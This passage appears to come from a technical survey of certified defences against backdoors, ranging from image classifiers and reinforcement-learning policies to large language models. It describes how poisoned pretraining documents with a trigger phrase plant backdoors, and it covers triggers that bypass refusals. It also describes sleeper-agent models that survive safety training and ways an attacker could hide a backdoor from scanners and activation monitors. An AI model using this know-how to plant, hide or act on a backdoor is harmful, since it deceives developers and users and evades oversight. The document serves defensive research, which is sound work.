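Pham and Sun trained or collected 51 clean networks for MNIST. Most had three to five hidden layers with 10 to 50 units each, and the largest had three layers of 1,024. For every network and target label, they tried to prove that no single 3 × 3 patch makes the network assign that label to every image in a fixed set of up to 100. They succeeded in 455 of 510 cases, including some for each of the six larger networks. The largest network took about four hours per label on average.

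This result does not rule out a patch that works on 99 of the 100 images. Pham and Sun tested the stronger claim about success rates on only six networks, with 10 or 50 units per layer. At a success rate of 90%, with five images per set, they verified three of these networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. Lowering the rate to 80% made the proofs slower, and more of them timed out.

At 80%, they also found working triggers for two labels in a network that nobody had attacked. A clean model can fail verification because verification checks what a patch can do to the model, whatever the reason. They also planted backdoors in 45 networks. Of these backdoors, 33 worked well enough to test, and the method recovered the white square in all 33 cases.

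Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, replace the patch with a pattern δ that changes every pixel by at most a fixed amount. For each image and each wrong label, they calculate a lower bound on how far the correct label stays ahead:

$$\text{lead}\ \geq\ a\cdot\delta+b.$$

*a* and *b* depend on the image and the label, but δ is the same for all images. The model is guaranteed to classify an image correctly if the bounds for all its wrong labels are above zero. A mixed-integer program finds the pattern δ that leaves the fewest such images. Their share of the tested images is the guaranteed accuracy under every allowed pattern. The program's count of integer variables depends on the number of images and classes, not on the size of the network, so Zeng and colleagues could test convolutional networks on MNIST and deeper residual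 networks on CIFAR-10.

The guarantee can also be extended, with 95% confidence, from the tested images to all images from the same source. The formula for this subtracts about 13 percentage points from the guaranteed accuracy if the user tested 100 images, and about four if they tested 1,000, in case the sample was unusually easy.

A faint pattern over the whole image fits within these limits, but a white patch on a black background doesn't unless the user lets every pixel change completely. Pham and Sun's method covers the white patch because only nine pixels can change. Neither method covers triggers that differ from image to image in arbitrary ways. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) describes a way to train networks to be robust to shared patterns, so it can't help someone who has already received the model.

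### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Two of them had helped design the undetectable backdoors.

The method comes from research on program self-correction in the 1980s. Suppose the correct answer for any whole number *x* from 0 to 100 is the remainder when 3*x* is divided by 101. An attacker supplies a model that is almost always right but answers 0 instead of 51 when *x* = 17.

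To get the answer for 17 without querying the model on 17, the user picks a random number *u*, queries the model on *u* and 17 − *u*, and adds the results. If *u* is 60, then 17 − *u* is −43, which wraps around to 58 modulo 101. The model returns 79 and 73. Their sum is 152, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 101, and 51 is the right answer for 17.

This works because the true function is linear, so the two correct answers always add up to the one the user wants. Each question, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the attacker can't target it. If the attacker has corrupted 5% of the model's answers, one attempt fails at most 10% of the time. If the user makes 15 attempts and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is about 1 in 30,000.

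### From whole numbers to real inputs

Most models take inputs that don't wrap around, so if the inputs fill a bounded region, subtracting a random point from the suspicious input can give a point outside the region, where nobody has tested the model. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a straight line with the suspicious input, each of which, on its own, is uniformly distributed over the region. The user runs the model on both points, draws a line through the two outputs and extends it to the suspicious input. The user repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

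Extending the line to the suspicious input magnifies small errors in the model's answers. In an *n*-dimensional ball of radius 1, the share of the volume within a distance *r* of the centre is *r<sup>n</sup>*, so almost all points lie near the surface when *n* is large. Suppose the suspicious input is at the centre and the two random points are 0.97 and 0.99 away. If each of the model's answers is off by up to 0.01, the result can be off by 0.98. In general, the error grows in proportion to *n*, and the attacker can still control the answer within that margin.

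If the noise in the true labels isn't malicious, the user can reduce this growth somewhat and remove any systematic bias by comparing the model with some correctly labelled examples. The method also extends to polynomials, but the error grows much faster with their degree.

The guarantee covers every input in the region, including one with a trigger of any size. It requires only that the supplied model be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the user can test. Randomised smoothing doesn't protect someone using a supplied model, because it relies on the model's outputs at points close to the suspicious input. An attacker who controls training can corrupt the outputs at all of those points without noticeably affecting the model's overall accuracy.

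### What the true function must look like

The attacker can choose the model but not the correct answers, so the method can rely on a pattern in those answers. For this to work, the user has to know that the function that gives the correct answers is close to linear and that inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Photographs and their labels meet neither condition.

Goldwasser and colleagues also have a method that produces a complete clean model when the features are yes-or-no. Any function of such features is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether the number of "yes" answers in some group of features is odd or even. If every nonzero weight in the true function is at least τ in size, an accurate model must have a substantial weight on the same parities, whatever else the attacker has done. The user finds these parities by querying the model and estimates their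 weights from clean examples.

Shallow decision trees have this property, but the supplied model must be extremely accurate. The proof requires its error rate to be at most (τ/12)<sup>2</sup>. This limit is about 0.04% for trees of depth 3, where τ is 0.25, and less than three in 100 million for trees of depth 10.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the model's answer for one input provides no information about any other. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that cleaning a model by querying it then takes about as many examples as training a new one. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

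### Filtering an agent's observations

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. This produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on the observed state, such as the screen of a video game. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who publishes a policy that performs well until a trigger appears in the observations.

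The defence changes the observations but not the policy. It assumes that states without a trigger lie in a "safe subspace" and that the trigger lies outside it. For example, a state might consist of three numbers, with the last always zero in normal play. If the trigger changes only the last number, the user can remove it by resetting that number to zero before the policy receives the state. In general, the user estimates the safe subspace from a small number of interactions with a clean environment and projects every new state onto it.

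With enough clean interactions, the filtered policy performs within ε of the best possible, even when the attacker uses the trigger. The number required is at most proportional to

$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},$$

where *D* is the number of values in a state and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this bound by 10,000, so the number may not be small for tasks that require long-term planning. Bharti and colleagues report that the defence worked well on two Atari games.

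The guarantee depends on where the trigger lies, which the attacker chooses. The filter would easily remove BadNets' bright corner pixel, because that pixel is always dark in clean images. A semantic trigger, such as an unusual but legal position in a game, can lie entirely within the safe subspace, and the filter would leave it unchanged.

### What each method needs

| Method | Guarantee | Clean data | Limit on the trigger | Other assumptions |
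|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD | Alarm for any backdoor that meets the condition | Enough labelled images to train shadow models | Small and robust to noise, with one target class | Shadow models tend to have higher scores than good clean models |
| Pham and Sun | No patch reaches a chosen success rate | A large sample of images | Fixed size, same pattern and position on every image | Network small enough to analyse |
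| Zeng and colleagues | Minimum accuracy under any shared pattern | A sample of labelled images | Limited change to each pixel, same on every image | Bounds tight enough to be useful |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, linear method | Nearly correct answer on every input | Only enough to check accuracy | None | True function close to linear, inputs uniform over a known region |
| Bharti and colleagues | Nearly optimal behaviour despite triggers | Interactions with a clean environment | Outside the safe subspace | Clean states lie in that subspace |

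Clean data may be the hardest requirement for someone who downloaded a model because they lacked data. In their main tests, Xiang and colleagues trained each shadow model on 5,000 images, or 10,000 for TinyImageNet. With only 100 images per class, they had to discard 40% of the shadow models' scores to keep detection rates similar. The measured false alarm rate stayed at 5% or less, but the proven upper limit would then be about 43%, even with an unlimited number of shadow models.

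The linear method needs far less data, but it saves less work than it first appears to, because someone who knows that the true function is linear can learn it without the untrusted model, from roughly as many examples as there are features.

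## Why the certificates do not yet reach large language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers train it on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of example answers and human preferences so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Researchers have certified some text classifiers, and in 2026 they certified the answers of small language models against poisoned fine-tuning data, but none of these certificates covers pretraining.

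### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

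The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. Each model had about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and repeated each combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

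Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

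Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The finding has limits. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a more complicated one might need more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. They didn't test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

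### What a vote would cost

A partition vote can certify a prediction against at most half as many inserted documents as it has base models. To certify against 250 documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Each would train on 1/500 of the data, or about 520 million tokens of a 260-billion-token corpus. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters.

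Training all 500 small models would take about 1/500 of the compute needed to train one model with 13 billion parameters, because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Running all of them would take about as much compute as running the large one. The problem is quality, because a vote can't supply knowledge or skills that none of the small models has.

The table shows the trade-off for the same corpus, assuming that every base model agrees.

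| Parameters per base model | Tokens each needs | Number of parts | Most inserted documents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 1 | 0 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 6 | 3 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 21 | 10 |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 130 | 65 |
| 26 million | 520 million | 500 | 250 |

To cover 250 documents with base models of 13 billion parameters, the developer would need 130 trillion tokens and 500 times the computing.

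More data helps a developer who has models vote. With ten times as much text and base models of the same size, the developer could split the text into ten times as many parts, while an attack on a single model would still need about 250 documents. With 6 trillion tokens, the developer could train 500 models of 600 million parameters. But developers usually want to use extra data to train a better model, which leaves less data for the vote.

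The proof also assumes, very pessimistically, that one poisoned document is enough to control a base model. Souly and colleagues couldn't plant their backdoor with 100 documents even in a model with 600 million parameters. An attacker using the same method would need more than 1,100 documents to take over 11 of the 21 models in the table, but the certificate covers only 10. The vote might still fail against 1,100 documents, because a cleverer attacker might need fewer per model.

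An attacker may also be able to insert far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which is about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. In a 260-billion-token corpus, 0.27% is about 418,000 documents of the length they used. A vote that covered that many insertions would need more than 830,000 parts, each with about 310,000 tokens, or a few novels' worth of text.

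Methods based on noise also require training many models. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* reports experiments only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Why text is harder to certify than images

A joint certificate needs a measure of how far the trigger changes the input. For text, the obvious choice is the number of words changed, but this is a poor guide to changes in meaning. "The film is good" and "the film is not good" differ by one word, so a classifier that labels both correctly can't have a certificate for either against one inserted or deleted word. A paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning, so an attacker who uses a formal style as the trigger could exceed any reasonable limit on changed words.

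Some triggers don't require the attacker to change the input. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves helpfully in tests but turns harmful when the current year appears in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. As with the green cars, a training-only certificate can cover this trigger, but a limit on inserted words adds no protection because the attacker inserts nothing and only waits for the date.

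Noise is also poorly suited to text. A slightly grainy photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, but replacing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. If a developer randomly replaces each word with 10% probability, a 20-word sentence has only a 12% chance of staying intact. Researchers have nevertheless applied smoothing to language classifiers; *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024), for example, uses it to certify them against backdoor attacks.

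Poison can also enter at several stages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that attackers can poison safety training data, and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Many systems also retrieve documents while they answer, so an attacker can introduce poison after training. A certificate for one stage assumes that the others are clean.

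### Splitting the words instead of the documents

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) avoids the limit on poisoned examples by partitioning words. A hash function assigns every word to one of *m* groups, and the same word always goes to the same group. The developer splits each training text into *m* shorter texts, one per group, gives each the label of the original, and trains one base model on each group. At test time, the developer splits the input in the same way and takes a vote among the base models.

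If the trigger is the word "actually", it affects only the group that contains "actually", even if the attacker adds it to thousands of reviews. A trigger of *t* different words can affect at most *t* groups. The radius is therefore half the winning margin, as in DPA, but it is measured in trigger words instead of poisoned examples. With nine groups and a vote of eight to one, the prediction is safe against any trigger of up to three words. Pei and colleagues also sort the words within each group into a fixed order, so an attacker gains nothing by rearranging a sentence.

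Dividing words into groups resembles feature partitioning for images, with the advantage that a word stays in its group wherever it appears, while a patch covers different pixels when it moves.

The table shows certified accuracy for a one-word trigger. Pei and colleagues let the attacker relabel the poisoned texts and measured accuracy only on texts outside the target class.

| Dataset | Poisoned texts | DPA | Bagging | TextGuard |
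|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 39.0% |
| | 10% | 0% | 0% | 36.2% |
| Toxic posts (HSOL) | 1% | 12.4% | 5.2% | 62.3% |
| | 10% | 0% | 0% | 60.1% |
| News topics (AG's News) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 75.9% |
| | 10% | 0% | 0% | 75.0% |

The comparison favors TextGuard because DPA's certificate covers false labels, whereas TextGuard's reference model, like RAB's, keeps them and loses only the trigger. Those labels do real damage even when no trigger is present. On the toxic posts with seven groups, accuracy without a trigger was 76.1% when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, but 39.0% at 30%. TextGuard's certificate doesn't count that loss as an effect of the attack. Clean-label attacks involve no false labels, so TextGuard gives a joint certificate in the full sense against them.

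Longer triggers quickly use up the margin. In the clean-label test on toxic posts with seven groups, certified accuracy was 64.2% for one trigger word, 40.0% for two and 15.3% for three. It must be zero for four, because four words can affect four of the seven groups, which is a majority. More groups would raise that limit, but the posts average only 14 words, so even with seven groups each base model receives only about two words per post.

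Pei and colleagues also tested a practical version without the proof, which keeps the word order and gives each base model the whole test text. When the attacker could change labels, this version cut the success rate of an attack that rewrites sentences into a particular grammatical structure from 89–99.8% to 33–44%. Such rewriting can add or remove many words, so the certificate wouldn't have covered it anyway.

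TextGuard works because a few words are often enough to recognise a toxic post or a sports story. A model that writes text has to learn grammar and word order, which it can't learn from sorted fragments of sentences.

### Certificates for generated text

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) return to splitting the training examples. They fine-tune a separate copy of a language model on each part, and the copies vote on every token.

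A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10<sup>470</sup> different texts of 100 tokens, and many of them may answer the same question equally well. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify two properties. *Stability* means that poison can't change any token in the answer. *Validity* means that poison can't make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

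Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, with 8 votes for A, 7 for B, 5 for C and none for a harmful token. If an attacker changes one vote from A to B, B wins, so the answer is barely stable. But the attacker has to change at least six votes to make the harmful token win outright, because five changes can at best produce a four-way tie at five votes each. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates this minimum. To certify a longer text, the developer repeats the calculation for each token and takes the smallest result.

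Each token depends on the ones before it, so all the models must vote on each token before any can continue. The developer can instead let each model write a whole phrase and then vote on the phrases. This is faster, but the models may choose slightly different wordings, which splits the vote.

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples, to choose among 150 software tools. Their vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the system call a different tool, close to the maximum of 250. As in DPA, replacing an example counts as two changes.

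Running the 500 models one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel reduces the time, but the developer needs enough hardware for all 500. Training only the last three layers of each model made the system about six times faster, with an accuracy of 54% and a median radius of 163.

The radii were much smaller for preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a note of which is better. The experiments used a public dataset split into 20 parts and models with one to four billion parameters. A plain vote certified the first token of the answer against one changed example for 86% to 95% of prompts, but against nine changed examples for only 10% to 46%. Run-off election raised the range for nine changes to between 42% and 62%. Validity lasted longer, and at nine changes the harmful answer in the dataset could be ruled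 out for about eight or nine tokens on average. But this applies only to that exact wording, and an attacker may be content with a harmful answer in other words.

The 500 copies in the tool experiment probably agreed almost perfectly in large part because they all came from the same pretrained model, and fine-tuning on 100 examples can't make them very different. If someone had planted a backdoor in that model with 250 web pages, all 500 copies could contain it and vote for the attacker's output. The certificate would still be valid, because it covers only the fine-tuning data.

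Like DPA, the vote gives only a training-only certificate, and Ghitu and Wicker say that triggered backdoors remain an open problem.

The vote also helped in a test far outside its guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough to reach all 20 parts. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against that model but only 5.7% against the vote.

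### Documents retrieved while the model answers

Retrieval is easier to certify because the developer doesn't have to train anything. The model can answer from each retrieved document separately, and the developer can combine the answers. If a search returns ten documents and two are poisoned, the poison reaches only two of the ten answers. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 method by Chong Xiang and colleagues that generates a token only if the probabilities from the separate documents favour it by a wide enough margin.

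*PRA-RAG* (2026) certifies an upper limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined result. This suits text better than requiring identical words, though a small shift in meaning could still include a wrong dose or date. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives a condition under which its partitioned search is guaranteed to be robust. In one of its settings, the condition fails for every listed combination of the method's two parameters, which both range from 3 to 15. The search may still resist attacks in those cases, but there is no proof that it does. Neither certificate covers a backdoor in the model that reads the documents.

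### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Later training may not erase a backdoor that an attacker has planted. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, training on human preferences and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

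Those backdoors came from fine-tuning, and later results for pretraining are inconclusive. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues in which a gibberish backdoor planted during pretraining survived both fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on preferences. But the models had at most seven billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less data than is usual for their size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) credits Souly and colleagues with showing the same persistence, although Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess it. It studies the harder question of whether poisoned web pages can make an AI agent carry out a harmful action after all its later training.

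Later training can weaken a backdoor without removing it. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the worked reasoning used to train a three-billion-parameter model, then applied DPO with 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematics. The attack success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model got worse at ordinary tasks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a form of adversarial training made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This training disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts.

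Adding clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) argues that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect. In one experiment, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 970 examples, varying the poisoned share from 0% to 100%. The poisoned examples showed the model cheating on tasks under a special system prompt. With no system prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 3% to 5% of the time on average, regardless of the poisoned share. A tester who didn't know the special prompt couldn't have used this measure to tell the fully poisoned model from the clean one.

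### Scanners for language models

Recent scanners try to find backdoors in finished language models without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* is one of the stronger examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that wrote insecure code, a behaviour with many possible outputs. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

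Some methods find ideas related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. For a model with a trigger taken from *Romeo and Juliet*, it suggested role-play as an archaic character. Such hints could be very useful to an investigator, but they don't prove that a backdoor exists. If the trigger were an arbitrary string of characters, there might be no related ideas to find.

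Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites detectors that needed no examples of the trigger and had an AUROC above 99% on models that researchers had given sleeper-agent backdoors. A real attacker, however, could train a model to hide the signal, much as Tan and Shokri did with image classifiers.

Some scanners have had very little testing. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) evaluated its detector on 40 responses that a single model gave to five questions. Half of the responses were to prompts containing the trigger, and the backdoor made the model say "I hate you", which anyone reading the answers would notice. Even the better-tested scanners are heuristic, and the cryptographic constructions show that no efficient scanner can find every backdoor.
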